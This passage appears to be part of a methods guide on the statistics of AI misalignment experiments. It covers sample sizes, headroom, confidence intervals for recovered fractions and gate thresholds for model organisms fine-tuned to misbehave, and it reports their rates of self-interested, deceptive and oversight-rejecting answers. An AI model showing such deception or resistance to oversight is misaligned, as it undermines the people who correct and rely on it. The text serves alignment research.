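Miller's example has 198 questions with right-or-wrong answers. He reports that raising the number of answers per question from one to ten reduces the minimum detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. He mistakenly uses 1/9 for the variance between questions, when the correlation of 0.5 he assumes implies 1/12. The corrected figures are 12.9 and 6.8 points, so the gain is slightly larger than he reports.

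### Two misaligned answers against eight

Suppose one arm gives 2 misaligned answers out of 40 and the other gives 8 out of 40. The second arm's misalignment rate is four times the first's, 20% compared with 5%. Fisher's exact test takes the 10 misaligned answers as given and calculates how often chance would split them at least this unevenly between two equal arms. This probability, the *p*-value, is 0.087, so the difference is not significant at the 5% level. With 9 misaligned answers in the second arm, the *p*-value would be 0.048.

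If the true rates were 5% and 20%, Fisher's test would detect the difference in only 41% of studies this size. Raising that to 80% would require about 88 answers per arm.

Fisher's test, like the intervals for a single rate, treats every answer as independent. If the 40 answers came from only eight questions, the test isn't valid for drawing conclusions about questions in general.

Suppose instead that both arms answered the same 40 questions once each. McNemar's test then uses only the questions on which the arms disagree. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) includes this test in a software library for comparing models. Totals of 2 and 8 misaligned answers can give quite different results, depending on how many questions both arms gave misaligned answers to.

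| Questions on which both arms were misaligned | Misaligned in the first arm only | Misaligned in the second arm only | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 6 | 0.031 |
| 1 | 1 | 7 | 0.070 |
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.109 |

Telling low rates apart requires far larger samples. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% takes about 4,000 independent answers per model. He also cites a study of nine open models whose misalignment rate rose from 0.07% to 0.68% after training on insecure code. Detecting that nearly tenfold increase in a single model would take roughly 1,600 answers per arm.

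### What a calibrated test could detect

Few misalignment studies report the smallest change they could have detected. Kaplan does so for each of his three tests, using comparisons that showed little or no change. He gives the minimum detectable differences in percentage points at 80% power.

| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen with reasoning: 75% harmful training data against none | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
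| Qwen with reasoning: harmful against correct examples in the prompt | 2.5 | 5.2 | 11.1 |
| Qwen without reasoning: correct-advice training against no training | 6.5 | 8.6 | 23.3 |
| Qwen without reasoning: 25% harmful training data against none | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama: correct-advice training against no training | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |
| Llama: prudent financial advice against correct medical advice | 8.3 | 7.6 | 20.5 |

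The tests of self-interest and oversight each collected 360 answers per arm, but the test of harmful requests collected only 70. A sample of 70 could miss a 15- or 20-point change in how often a model refuses, and many published comparisons use about that many answers or fewer. To detect a 5-point shift in self-interest on the noisier models, Kaplan would have needed 50 to 140 questions instead of 30.

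He calculated these figures after the experiments, which is legitimate because they depend only on the standard errors. Statisticians object to putting the observed effect into the power calculation, because a large effect then makes the study look powerful even if the effect was mostly luck.

### Significant differences are too large on average

In the running example, a difference must be at least 8.8 points to be significant. If the true difference is 5 points, any significant result with the correct sign overstates it by at least 3.8 points. *Beyond Power Calculations* (Gelman and Carlin, 2014) measures this overstatement with the *exaggeration ratio*, the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect.

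| True difference | Chance of a significant result | Average size when significant | Share with the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 7% | 10.7 points | 11% |
| 5 points | 20% | 11.3 points | 0.5% |
| 10 points | 61% | 12.8 points | below 0.1% |
| 12.5 points | 80% | 14.1 points | below 0.1% |

Statistically significant results average nearly the same size whether the true difference is 2 points or 5, so their size depends more on the noise in the test than on the treatment. Gelman and Carlin find that exaggerated estimates become a problem when power falls below 50%, and estimates with the wrong sign become a problem when it falls below 10%.

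One of Gelman and Carlin's examples is a survey that reported a 17-point difference in voting preferences between women at different stages of the menstrual cycle, with a standard error of 8.1 points. They put the largest plausible difference at about 2 points, based on research showing how little voters change their preferences during campaigns. If the true difference were 2 points, a survey like this would have 6% power. Its statistically significant estimates would average 9.7 times the true size, and 24% of them would be in the wrong direction.

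Exaggerated estimates do the most damage when a team uses a pilot to choose the size of its next study. Suppose a team tests ten remedies with 40 answers per arm, and every remedy has a true effect of 5 points. About two will look significant, with an average measured gain of 11 points. If the team plans a follow-up to detect an 11-point gain, it will collect 52 answers per arm and have only a 25% chance of confirming each remedy. Gelman and Carlin advise basing the assumed effect on outside evidence, and trying a range of values when such evidence is scarce.

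Kaplan saw some shrinkage of this kind. In a preliminary run covering seven kinds of behaviour, training on harmful advice lowered alignment on self-interest by about 18 points. He chose that behaviour for further study partly because the change was large, wrote new questions, and measured a drop of 12 points. The two results are compatible because the early estimate was imprecise, with an interval from about 7 to 30 points. The new questions may also have contributed to the difference.

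Statisticians disagree about how useful the calculation is. Gelman, its co-inventor, wrote in *More on my paper with John Carlin on Type M and Type S errors* (2016) that he would not typically use it himself, because he prefers not to summarise results by significance at all. Lakens, in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool* (2025), found this surprising because the original article forcefully recommends the calculation for designing and interpreting studies. Gelman's reason is sound for a study that reports every estimate with its interval, because the average over all results is then unbiased. But a team that pursues only the remedies whose scores clear a threshold is selecting them by their results, so the table describes its situation well.

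### Many arms and many checkpoints

Each extra comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. If a team compares ten useless remedies with one run of the untreated model, using the 8.8-point critical level each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 29%. With a separate untreated run for each remedy, it would be 40%. When the remedies share an untreated run, false alarms tend to come together, because one unluckily low baseline makes every remedy look good.

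*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) simulated four equally good models answering the same 400 questions. Testing all six pairs at the 5% level produced at least one false difference in 19% of simulations. The Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons, reduced this to 4%. In real results from six small open models on 1,497 questions, 5 of the 15 pairs differed significantly before the correction and 3 did after it.

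Bonferroni makes real effects harder to find. For ten remedies in the running example, it raises the critical level from 8.8 to 12.6 points and the minimum detectable difference from 12.5 to 16.3. Holm's method gives the same protection and is never less powerful. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 5%/10, the next smallest with 5%/9, and so on, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. For comparing every pair among several models, Mandujano Reyes recommends Tukey's test if every model answered the same independent questions, and an explicit correction such as Holm's if the questions come in related groups.

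The correction for multiple comparisons has to cover every comparison the team made, including those it doesn't report. Chandrahas applied Holm's method to all 36 pairs among nine models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with 14,042 questions. After the correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, although each of the three would have been if tested alone. He had only the overall scores, so he couldn't compare the models question by question. That paired analysis might show significant differences between some of these models.

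With only eight questions, a significant result may be impossible after correcting for multiple comparisons. One test in Chandrahas's library flips the sign of each question's difference in every possible combination and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. Eight questions give 2⁸ = 256 combinations, so even if all eight scores improve, the *p*-value can't be lower than 2/256, or about 0.008. After a Bonferroni correction for seven or more comparisons, this test can't find a significant difference, however large the improvement.

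The same problem arises when comparing checkpoints within a single training run. Suppose a model's true average alignment score stays at 71 throughout training, and a researcher measures it at 20 checkpoints with 40 answers each. The highest of the 20 measured averages will typically be about 77, the same as the score after treatment in the running example. A researcher who picks the best checkpoint should measure it again with new answers before reporting its score.

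Sampling noise can also cause false alarms. A model with a steady misalignment rate of 3% would cross Nghiem and colleagues' danger threshold (5 misaligned answers out of 72) at about 6.5% of checkpoints, so a run of 20 would have a 74% chance of at least one alarm. Requiring two alarms in a row would cut this to about 7%, but would delay warnings of real changes. A lasting change in the model would also affect the next checkpoint, while a high count caused by sampling noise is unlikely to recur in a fresh set of answers.

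### When a small sample is enough

Researchers often defend small samples by saying they are looking for large effects. This is justified if the effect really is large. In the running example, a study with 40 answers per arm would detect a true difference of 20 points 99% of the time, and one with 16 would detect it 80% of the time. If a model gives no misaligned answers in 40 before fine-tuning and 6 in 40 afterwards, Fisher's test gives a *p*-value of 0.026. Kaplan's 30-point shift in Qwen without reasoning would show up even in a fairly crude test.

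As an extreme case, Wang says nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem. He adds that once the surprise is over, a test still has to meet the usual statistical standards. Similarly, a single vicious answer may prove that misalignment occurs, but one such answer from each of two models doesn't show that they are equally dangerous.

The defence fails when the only evidence for a large effect is the small study itself. The exaggeration table shows why it is wrong to believe, as Gelman and Carlin say people commonly do, that a significant result from a weak study is especially impressive because the effect overcame so much noise. The reason to expect a large effect has to come from elsewhere, such as earlier experiments with the same training data and a similar model.

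A small study is imprecise even when the effect is large. With 40 answers per arm, an observed improvement of 20 points has a 95% interval from about 11 to 29. That is enough to show that a remedy works on these questions, but seldom enough to choose between remedies. Suppose one remedy raises the average by 10 points and another by 6. Only the 10-point gain is significant, but that doesn't show the first remedy is better, because the 4-point difference between them is less than one standard error. Detecting a true difference of that size would take about 390 answers per arm.

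## Headroom: how much misalignment a test of a remedy needs

A remedy can't remove more misalignment than a model has. If fine-tuning lowered a model's average alignment score by 5 points, even a perfect remedy would raise it by only 5. A study with 40 answers per arm would detect that gain 20% of the time. The size of the misalignment therefore limits which remedies a researcher can test.

### Room to rise and room to fall

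*Headroom* is how far a score can still move in the direction being tested. When researchers test whether fine-tuning causes misalignment, a model that already misbehaves in a share *r* of its answers has a headroom of 1 − *r*, the most its rate of misbehavior can rise.

When they test a remedy, the headroom is the gap between the model organism and its aligned control, which is ideally the same original model fine-tuned on harmless data:

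headroom for a remedy = control's average alignment score − organism's average alignment score.

A model's misalignment rate can have plenty of room to rise, yet fine-tuning can raise it too little to test a remedy. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B on thirteen harmful datasets. Its misalignment rate was 13.5% beforehand, so it had 86.5 points of room to rise, but it rose only to 13.7%, which left a remedy only 0.2 points to remove. They suspect that their fine-tuning method, which changed the attention weights in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, had little effect on a model of this design.

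### The headroom requirement

Suppose a remedy removes a fraction *f* of the misalignment, and the organism's headroom is *H*. The remedy then raises the average score by *f* × *H*. A study can detect this reliably only if the gain is at least the minimum detectable difference, so

*H* ≥ minimum detectable difference / *f*.

In the running example, the minimum detectable difference is 12.5 points for 40 answers per arm on the same eight questions.

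| Share of the misalignment removed | Headroom needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | 12.5 points |
| 75% | 16.7 points |
| 50% | 25 points |
| 25% | 50 points |

A test of a remedy that removes half the misalignment needs 25 points of headroom, almost three times the noise floor of 8.8. If the organism averages 71, its control would have to average 96. If the control averages 90, the headroom is 19 points, the remedy raises the organism's average by 9.5, and the study has a 57% chance of detecting that gain.

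An organism that scores 8.8 points below its control barely clears the noise floor. This is evidence that the organism is misaligned, but not that the study could measure a reduction. A remedy that removed half of the gap would raise the score by 4.4 points, and the study would detect that about one time in six. Raising the detection rate to 80% would take about 324 answers per arm instead of 40.

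Published values of *f* vary widely. Schreiber and Goldstein avoided 76.5% of the misalignment in GPT-4o by training it at 3% of the usual learning rate, and the model kept 97.7% of its performance on the training task. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, blocking a small set of internal directions throughout fine-tuning prevented all the measured misalignment, but removing the same directions after fine-tuning lowered the misalignment rate by only about 36%. With 40 answers per arm, a test of a remedy that weak would need 35 points of headroom.

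An estimate of *f* from a small earlier study is probably too high, because effects that reach significance in small studies are usually overestimates. It is safer to set *f* to the smallest fraction that would make the remedy worth using. Comparing remedies takes even more headroom. To distinguish a remedy that removes 80% of the misalignment from one that removes 50%, the study needs headroom of 12.5/0.3, or about 42 points.

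The requirement differs for misalignment rates because the noise changes with the rate. The table gives the approximate number of independent answers needed to detect a remedy that halves the rate, assuming the control never misbehaves. Fisher's exact test requires about 10% to 25% more answers.

| Organism's misalignment rate | Answers per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|
| 5% | 900 |
| 10% | 430 |
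| 20% | 200 |
| 40% | 80 |
| 60% | 40 |

With 40 answers per arm, even a remedy that eliminates misalignment completely needs an organism with a rate of about 19%.

One way to get more headroom is to train a more misaligned organism. The table shows how far each version of Qwen that Kaplan trained scored below its control on self-interest questions answered without reasoning. The last column assumes a minimum detectable difference of 8 points, which he calculated for the 25% version. The more misaligned versions are probably noisier, so their true figures would be somewhat higher.

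| Harmful share of training data | Headroom | Smallest fraction a remedy must remove |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 4.7 points | Not even 100% is enough |
| 50% | 15.0 points | 53% |
| 75% | 30.4 points | 26% |
| 100% | 42.9 points | 19% |

The more extreme organism makes the test more sensitive, but it may be less like the models the remedy is meant for. A result from the 100% version would need confirmation on a milder one, with more questions to make up for the smaller headroom.

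### Floors and ceilings

The same weights had far less headroom with reasoning switched on. The 75% version had only 1.2 points, below the minimum detectable difference of 3.2, so Kaplan's test could not reliably have detected even a perfect remedy. Headroom therefore depends on the whole arm, including its settings.

Part of the reason is a *ceiling effect*, in which scores are so close to the top of the scale that differences between models have little room to show. Reasoning raised the control's rate of aligned answers from 84% to 97%. A finer scale did not help. A second judge, which rated answers from 1 to 7, gave 97% of the control's answers a 7 and found almost no difference between the two models. Kaplan argues that the ceiling can't explain everything, because the 30-point gap without reasoning is far larger than a ceiling could hide.

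A *floor effect* is the same problem at the bottom of the scale. If a remedy raises every answer's alignment score from 5 to 25, the average improves by 20 points, but every answer is still below the cut-off of 30, so the misalignment rate stays at 100%.

The choice of measure can change the headroom. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the judge scored more than four-fifths of the model organism's answers at 20 or 30, and of those two scores, only 20 counted as misaligned. The misalignment rate was 28%, while the average alignment score was 34, about 60 points below an untouched model's. The paper used the average as its main judged measure for this experiment, partly because the rate depended heavily on how often the judge gave a 20 instead of a 30.

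Another of the study's comparisons would not have worked at any cut-off. The study fine-tuned one set of models on insecure code and a control set on the same code presented as teaching material, which normally causes much less misalignment. Across 400 answers per model, the insecure-code models had misalignment rates of 1.8% to 5.2%, and the controls had rates of 4.5% to 8.0%. The original model gave no misaligned answers, so both kinds of fine-tuning had some effect. But the insecure-code models had no more misalignment than their matched controls, which left no headroom for testing a remedy aimed at the harmful intent of the code. For this comparison, the study used a more sensitive measure, based on how much probability a model assigns to a fixed misaligned answer compared with a fixed aligned one.

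The same limit applies to tests for *regressions*, which are changes that make a system worse. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, planted seven defects in an airline's AI customer-service agent. A defect can't lower the score on a task that the agent already fails or that doesn't involve the broken part. If *b* of the *N* tasks involve the broken part and the agent passed them beforehand, the defect can lower the pass rate by at most *b*/*N*.

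Yadav counted a defect as detected only if the pass rate dropped by more than 10 percentage points. Five of the defects could be traced to particular tasks, and for four of those five, the largest possible drop was 10 points or less. For one defect, Yadav removed the tool for cancelling reservations. Seven of the 50 hand-written tasks needed that tool, and the intact agent had passed three of them. The broken agent failed all three, the most it could lose from the defect, but its total rose from 25 passes to 27 because it gained more passes by chance on other tasks than it lost on these.

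A researcher can calculate this limit for a remedy before testing it. If an organism gave 3 misaligned answers out of 40, a remedy can lower that rate by at most 7.5 percentage points. But a high limit doesn't guarantee that a test will detect an effect. When Yadav cut the agent's instructions to their first 40%, the pass rate on 90 generated tasks fell by only 2 points out of a possible 49. The limit also depends on correctly identifying which tasks a defect affects. In a retail version of the test, an agent that always transferred customers to a human lost 17 points, although Yadav's method had linked none of the tasks to that defect.

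### Dividing by the headroom

Because headroom differs between models and behaviours, some researchers divide by it to make results comparable. EMERGE, the benchmark of Domingues and colleagues, measures the effect of fine-tuning as

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before).

A rise from 70% to 85% and a rise from 5% to 52.5% both give a shift of 0.5, because each covers half the remaining distance to 100%. This matters most for deception, where the base rates were already 46% to 70%. For base rates in that range, Gemma-4-31B's deception shift of 0.425 means a raw rise of 13 to 23 percentage points. Domingues and colleagues warn about the limited headroom and also publish the raw differences.

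This formula divides by how far the misalignment rate could have risen, so it is a poor measure of a remedy. A remedy that lowers the rate from 70% to 40% would score −1.0, while one that lowers it from 30% to zero would score only −0.43, even though no measured misalignment remained.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, divide by the room for improvement. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 invent and test training methods against ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. They score each method on several benchmarks by its

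closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline),

where the baseline is the untrained model's measured score and the optimum is a perfect score of 1.

A perfect score is a sensible reference for failures that released models already have. For a model organism, the gap to a perfect score includes both the misalignment that fine-tuning added and flaws that the control shares. Suppose the organism averages 71, the control 90 and the treated model 80.5. The remedy has removed half of the added misalignment but closed only 33% of the gap to 100. Removing all of the added misalignment would close 66%.

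Both formulas become unstable when little headroom is left. Suppose a method has no effect and the baseline comes out 0.02 too low by chance. The closed fraction is then 0.04 if the model's true score is 0.50, but 0.29 if it is 0.95.

Chen and colleagues combine the benchmarks with a geometric mean, the *k*th root of the product of the *k* closed fractions. A method scores zero if it leaves any benchmark at or below its baseline, so the score favors methods that improve every benchmark. The score is also sensitive to noise in the weakest benchmark. Closed fractions of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.01 give a score of 0.15, but raising the last fraction to 0.05 gives 0.26.

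### Confidence intervals for a recovered fraction

In the running example, the natural ratio for a remedy is the fraction of the headroom it recovers:

recovered fraction = (treated − organism) / (control − organism).

Confidence intervals for ratios are usually calculated with the delta method, which treats the ratio as changing linearly with small changes in the averages. *On the construction of confidence intervals for ratios of expectations* (2019) shows with simulations that, when the denominator is close to zero, these intervals can contain the true value much less often than they should.

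Fieller's method avoids this approximation by testing every possible value of the ratio. If the true ratio is *c*, the numerator minus *c* times the denominator has a true mean of zero. The interval contains every *c* for which the measured difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero.

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) derives the interval for two independent averages, but the numerator and denominator in a remedy test are not independent, because both include the organism's score. If the three arms have independent errors and the same standard error *s*, the standard error to use for each candidate ratio *c* is *s* × √(2(1 − *c* + *c*²)).

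The table applies both methods to four results with a standard error of 3.2 points per arm. In each case the remedy seems to have recovered exactly half the headroom.

| Measured headroom | Measured gain | 95% interval, delta method | 95% interval, Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 points | 25 points | 35% to 65% | 35% to 65% |
| 25 points | 12.5 points | 20% to 80% | 18% to 82% |
| 12 points | 6 points | −13% to 113% | −43% to 143% |
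| 8 points | 4 points | −45% to 145% | No limits |

With 8 points of measured headroom, Fieller's interval includes every number. This is correct because the data are compatible with zero headroom, in which case the fraction recovered is undefined. *Ratios* (2007) explains that Fieller's limits are finite only when the denominator differs significantly from zero. The delta method gives finite limits in the last row too, which makes the result look more informative than it is.

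Fieller's method can also give a stranger result, in which it rules out only a bounded range of values. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (2007) explains this case and two others with diagrams. If the measured headroom were 6 points and the gain 15, the method would rule out only the values between −355% and 102%. The remedy would clearly have improved the score, but the data wouldn't show what fraction of the misalignment it had removed.

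*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a ratio only if the confidence interval for its denominator excludes zero. Otherwise it reports that the reference is unusable. This rule prevents a small change in a barely misaligned model from appearing as a large percentage reduction. Publishing the raw gain and the headroom next to the ratio lets readers check whether a large percentage reflects only a small change.

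### Choosing an organism by its score

Suppose a team trains five equally misaligned organisms, measures each one and its own control with 40 answers, and keeps the organism with the largest measured headroom. Each measurement of headroom has a standard error of 4.5 points. The largest of five such measurements exceeds the true value by 1.16 standard errors on average, so the team overestimates the chosen organism's headroom by about 5 points.

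A pass mark similarly inflates estimates of headroom. Suppose an organism's true headroom is 25 points, and the team goes ahead only if the measured headroom is at least 25. The measurements that pass average 28.6, which is 3.6 points too high.

In medicine, the later return towards the true value is called *regression to the mean*. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes how it arises when a trial admits only patients whose symptoms exceed a threshold. Some of them were having an unusually bad day, so they would improve without treatment. *A tutorial on the use of exploratory efficacy outcomes* gives the ratio needed to calculate the bias. For a single organism,

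average excess = standard error × φ(*a*) / (1 − Φ(*a*)),

where *a* is the threshold minus the true headroom, divided by the standard error. Here φ(*a*) is the height of the standard normal curve at *a*, and Φ(*a*) is the area to its left. When the true headroom equals the threshold, *a* is zero and the ratio is 0.80, which gives the 3.6 points. An organism whose true headroom is 20.5 points looks 6.8 points too misaligned on the occasions when it passes. At 29.5 points, the excess is only 1.3.

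The organism and the control are equally noisy, so each accounts for half of the 3.6 points, with the organism's average 1.8 points too low and the control's 1.8 too high. If the team reuses the organism's old score as the baseline for testing a remedy, one that does nothing will appear to recover 1.8 points. The chance that it looks like a significant improvement rises from 2.5% to about 4.5%.

Reuse does more damage if the five organisms share one control. The chosen organism then looks only 3.7 points more misaligned than it is, but all of that error is in its own score, so an inert remedy appears to recover 3.7 points. The chance of a false success is about 9%.

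To remove this bias, the team samples new baseline answers from the organism after choosing it, ideally in the same session as the treated model, and uses only those in the comparison. Averaging equal numbers of old and new answers would leave half the bias. If the team is estimating a recovered fraction, it also needs new answers from the control. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* makes a similar suggestion for pain trials. Patients may enrol during a flare-up, so repeated assessments before treatment give a better picture of their usual symptoms.

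Measuring an effect again can change how large a study needs to be. Kaplan's estimate of the drop in self-interest shrank from about 18 points to 12 on new questions, so a remedy that removed half of the drop would gain 6 points instead of 9. Detecting the smaller gain would take more than twice as many questions.

Yadav also remeasured a baseline. On the seven tasks that needed the cancellation tool, the intact agent had passed three and the broken agent none, a drop of 43 points. Yadav then ran each task three more times with both agents. The broken agent again passed none, but the intact agent passed only 3 of 21 attempts, all on the same task. The tool was just as broken as before, but the drop shrank to 14 points because the first baseline had been too high.

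Selecting remedies by their scores creates the same bias. Chen and colleagues note that their best method is the highest of roughly 150 noisy results, so its score is too high. They therefore also tested their chosen methods with Petri, a separate audit that simulates conversations, and did not use its results to choose any method.

### Checking that the test can detect a remedy

In drug regulation, *assay sensitivity* is a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one (international guideline, quoted in EFSPI 2024). A US notice about the draft guideline (govinfo) calls it particularly important in trials meant to show that two treatments are equivalent. Two treatments can give the same result because both work or because the trial could not have detected a difference. Similarly, a treated model organism may match its control because the remedy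 worked or because the organism was hardly misaligned to begin with.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* checked its test on models whose condition was already known. The judge first scored the two reference answers correctly. It then rated 400 answers from the untouched model, found none misaligned and gave them an average alignment score of 94.3. A judge that merely penalised the model's style would have failed this check.

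The study also required a published organism to have a misalignment rate of at least 15%. Below that, the test would have had too little room to show a strong reduction, so the study would have stopped before paying for any fine-tuning. The organism reached 24.0%, and 27.9% in a later evaluation. These checks would expose a badly faulty judge, but the study acknowledges that they could miss a small, consistent error in the judge's scores.

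A 15% misalignment rate is reasonable for testing a remedy expected to remove nearly all the misalignment, but it may be too low for testing a weaker one. A remedy that removed a third of the misalignment would lower the rate by 5 points, while the standard error for a single arm is about 3.4 points, based on the interval for the study's own organisms.

Blocking the persona directions during training lowered the misalignment rate from 27.7% to zero, so the test could detect a large reduction. Blocking the same number of random directions left the rate at 27.5% and changed the average alignment score by only 0.9 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 2.2. The blocking procedure alone did not produce an apparent improvement.

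A remedy may remove all the misalignment that a test detects and still leave misalignment that the test doesn't provoke. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) examined three common remedies: mixing harmless examples into the training data, fine-tuning afterwards on examples of good behaviour, and inoculation prompting, where the training prompts include an added instruction calling for the bad behaviour. With each remedy, models could appear aligned on standard questions but misbehave when a prompt resembled the harmful training data or, for inoculation, the added instruction. A researcher who wants to claim that a remedy removed the misalignment therefore needs to measure the headroom with such prompts as well, and repeat the measurement after treatment.

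## How to justify a gate threshold fixed in advance

In the running example, the researcher promised to continue only if the treated model's average alignment score reached 75, and it was 77. The threshold was 4 points above the untreated model's measured average of 71. Because both averages are noisy, a treatment that did nothing would pass about 19% of the time, and one that raised the score by 12.5 points would pass 97% of the time. Those odds may suit a first screen of many treatments, but they make a pass weak evidence that any one treatment works.

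Fixing the threshold in advance stops researchers from moving it to fit the result. If they would have accepted 73 as readily as 75, their threshold is in effect 73, which a useless treatment clears 33% of the time. A fixed rule also stops them from switching to a different measure. In Zhu and Zhang's next-day replay, 78 of 100 ten-place rankings came back unchanged, but the plan required 99. Without that plan, Zhu and Zhang could have compared only first places or pairs of solutions and called the judge nearly stable. The plan had ruled out basing the verdict on either measure, so they reported a failure.

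Fixing a threshold in advance does not justify the number chosen. A team can commit to a round number that nobody has defended, or to one that no working instrument could reach, and then follow its plan faithfully but learn nothing from the outcome.

### Four grounds for a number

A headroom gate checks whether a model organism is misaligned enough to test a remedy on. With 40 answers from the organism and 40 from its control, the measured headroom has a standard error of 4.5 points.

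The noise floor gives a threshold of 8.8 points. This threshold is well justified when the gate only needs to support the claim that the organism is more misaligned than its control, but not when the misalignment must also be large enough to matter or to study.

A threshold can instead come from the smallest effect that matters. In his study of methods that make models cheaper to run, Kaplan set this at 0.3 points on the judge's 7-point scale before the main run. A method counts as harmless if the 90% confidence interval for the change in quality lies entirely within 0.3 points of zero. One of the methods provably leaves the distribution of the model's output unchanged, apart from rounding, yet on a Llama model it scored 0.14 points lower, with a 95% interval from −0.27 to −0.01. A rule based on significance alone would have rejected this method, but it passes under the 0.3-point limit.

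Kaplan justifies the 0.3-point threshold by saying that it was the smallest difference his pilots could resolve and that it was smaller than any effect the judge had flagged as noticeable. Neither reason shows that users would not mind a loss of 0.3 points. The first concerns only how precisely the pilots could measure, and the second uses what the judge noticed as a proxy for what a reader would notice.

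An unchanged model can fail even a well-chosen limit if the sample is too small. With Kaplan's 220 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.84 points, an unchanged model would almost always pass. With the 40 prompts he planned for a single subject, it would pass less than half the time. For programming, where he planned 60 prompts and the standard deviation is 1.4 points, it would almost never pass. For an unchanged model to pass 90% of the time, he would need about 85 prompts for an ordinary subject and 236 for programming.

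The threshold can also be based on the headroom required by the next experiment. A study with 40 answers per arm needs 25 points of true headroom to detect a remedy that removes half the misalignment. A gate only estimates the organism's true headroom, so 25 is not necessarily the right threshold.

Finally, a team can weigh the consequences of each kind of mistake. If the gate passes an unsuitable organism, the team runs a remedy test that will probably fail to detect a working remedy. If it fails a suitable one, the team trains another or abandons a project that would have worked. To weigh these consequences alongside the needs of the next experiment, the team has to know how often each mistake occurs.

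### The operating characteristic of a headroom gate

The *operating characteristic* of a gate is its probability of passing, as a function of the true value it is meant to check. If the measurement has a normal error,

probability of passing = Φ((true headroom − threshold) / standard error),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution below *x*. The table applies this to three thresholds.

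| True headroom | Threshold 8.8 | Threshold 19.3 | Threshold 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 2% | below 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 12.5 points | 80% | 6% | 0.3% |
| 20 points | 99% | 56% | 13% |
| 25 points | over 99.9% | 90% | 50% |
| 30 points | over 99.9% | 99% | 87% |

The next experiment needs 25 points of headroom, but a gate threshold of 25 points rejects half of the organisms whose true headroom is exactly 25. An organism would need almost 31 points of true headroom to pass 90% of the time.

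By contrast, a threshold set at the noise floor is too lenient. An organism with 12.5 points of headroom would pass 80% of the time, even though the study would then have only a 29% chance of detecting a remedy that removes half the misalignment. In more than half of attempts with such an organism, the team would run the whole remedy test and miss a remedy that works.

The threshold of 19.3 is derived from target error rates. To pass a suitable organism at least 90% of the time, the threshold can be at most 19.3, which is 1.28 standard errors below that organism's headroom of 25 points. To pass an organism with 12.5 points of headroom at most 10% of the time, it must be at least 18.2, which is 1.28 standard errors above 12.5. Any threshold from 18.2 to 19.3 meets both targets. Meeting both is possible only if the two headrooms are at least 2.56 standard errors apart, which in this example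 requires at least 34 answers per arm. A team with fewer answers has to collect more or accept higher error rates.

Unequal costs shift the threshold. Suppose every organism has a true headroom of either 12.5 or 25 points. The threshold that minimises the expected cost is then

18.75 + 1.6 × ln *R*,

where 18.75 is the midpoint between the two and 1.6 is the squared standard error divided by the 12.5-point gap. *R* is the cost of a wrong pass times the share of organisms that are unsuitable, divided by the cost of a wrong failure times the share that are suitable. If *R* is 1, the threshold is the midpoint. If *R* is 10, it rises to 22.4, where the gate passes 72% of suitable organisms and 1% of unsuitable ones. If *R* is 0.1, it falls to 15.1, and the figures become 99% and 28%. A tenfold change in the costs therefore moves the threshold by less than one standard error, so rough guesses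 about costs are usually good enough.

### When the standard error is itself uncertain

These calculations treat the standard error of 4.5 points as known. If it was estimated from a pilot with five answers to each of eight questions in both arms, the true value could plausibly be from 3.8 to 5.4 points. The gate would still work about as intended across that range, because a threshold of 19.3 points would pass a suitable organism 85% to 93% of the time and an unsuitable one 4% to 10% of the time.

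If the standard error of 4.5 points was estimated from three repeat runs, the true value could be as high as 28 points. At 28 points, the same gate would do little better than chance, passing a suitable organism 58% of the time and an unsuitable one 40% of the time.

To guard against this, the researcher can plan with an upper confidence limit on the standard error. For the larger pilot, the upper 95% limit is 5.2 points. The suitable and unsuitable organisms would then have to be about 13.4 points apart for any threshold to meet both targets, but they are only 12.5 apart. Asking each question six times instead of five lowers the limit to 4.8 points, and a threshold of 18.75 then just meets both targets.

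The pilot may also have missed some of the noise. If the two arms run in separate sessions that each shift the average by about 2 points, the standard error is 5.3, and the threshold of 19.3 passes 86% of suitable organisms and 10% of unsuitable ones. The spread may depend on the organism as well. If a badly misaligned organism's answers vary by 30 points and its control's by 10, the standard error is 5.0 and a suitable organism passes 87% of the time. Unlike the formula above, a simulation can use a different spread for each kind of organism.

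### Two gates that could not be passed

Zhu and Zhang wanted to know whether a language model can predict from the first steps of a solution whether the final answer will be right. They couldn't answer the question because the model they used as an observer failed the gates meant to check its reliability.

For the first of these gates, another model wrote four solutions to each of 80 arithmetic tasks. The observer read part of a solution and gave the probability that its answer would be correct. Zhu and Zhang repeated a tenth of these measurements and checked five conditions, four of which the observer met. Its probabilities typically moved by 0.007 between repeats, within the limit of 0.03. The observer failed the fifth condition, which compared how its probabilities ranked the four solutions in the original and the repeat. The typical rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0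 means no relation, was 0.40 and had to be at least 0.90.

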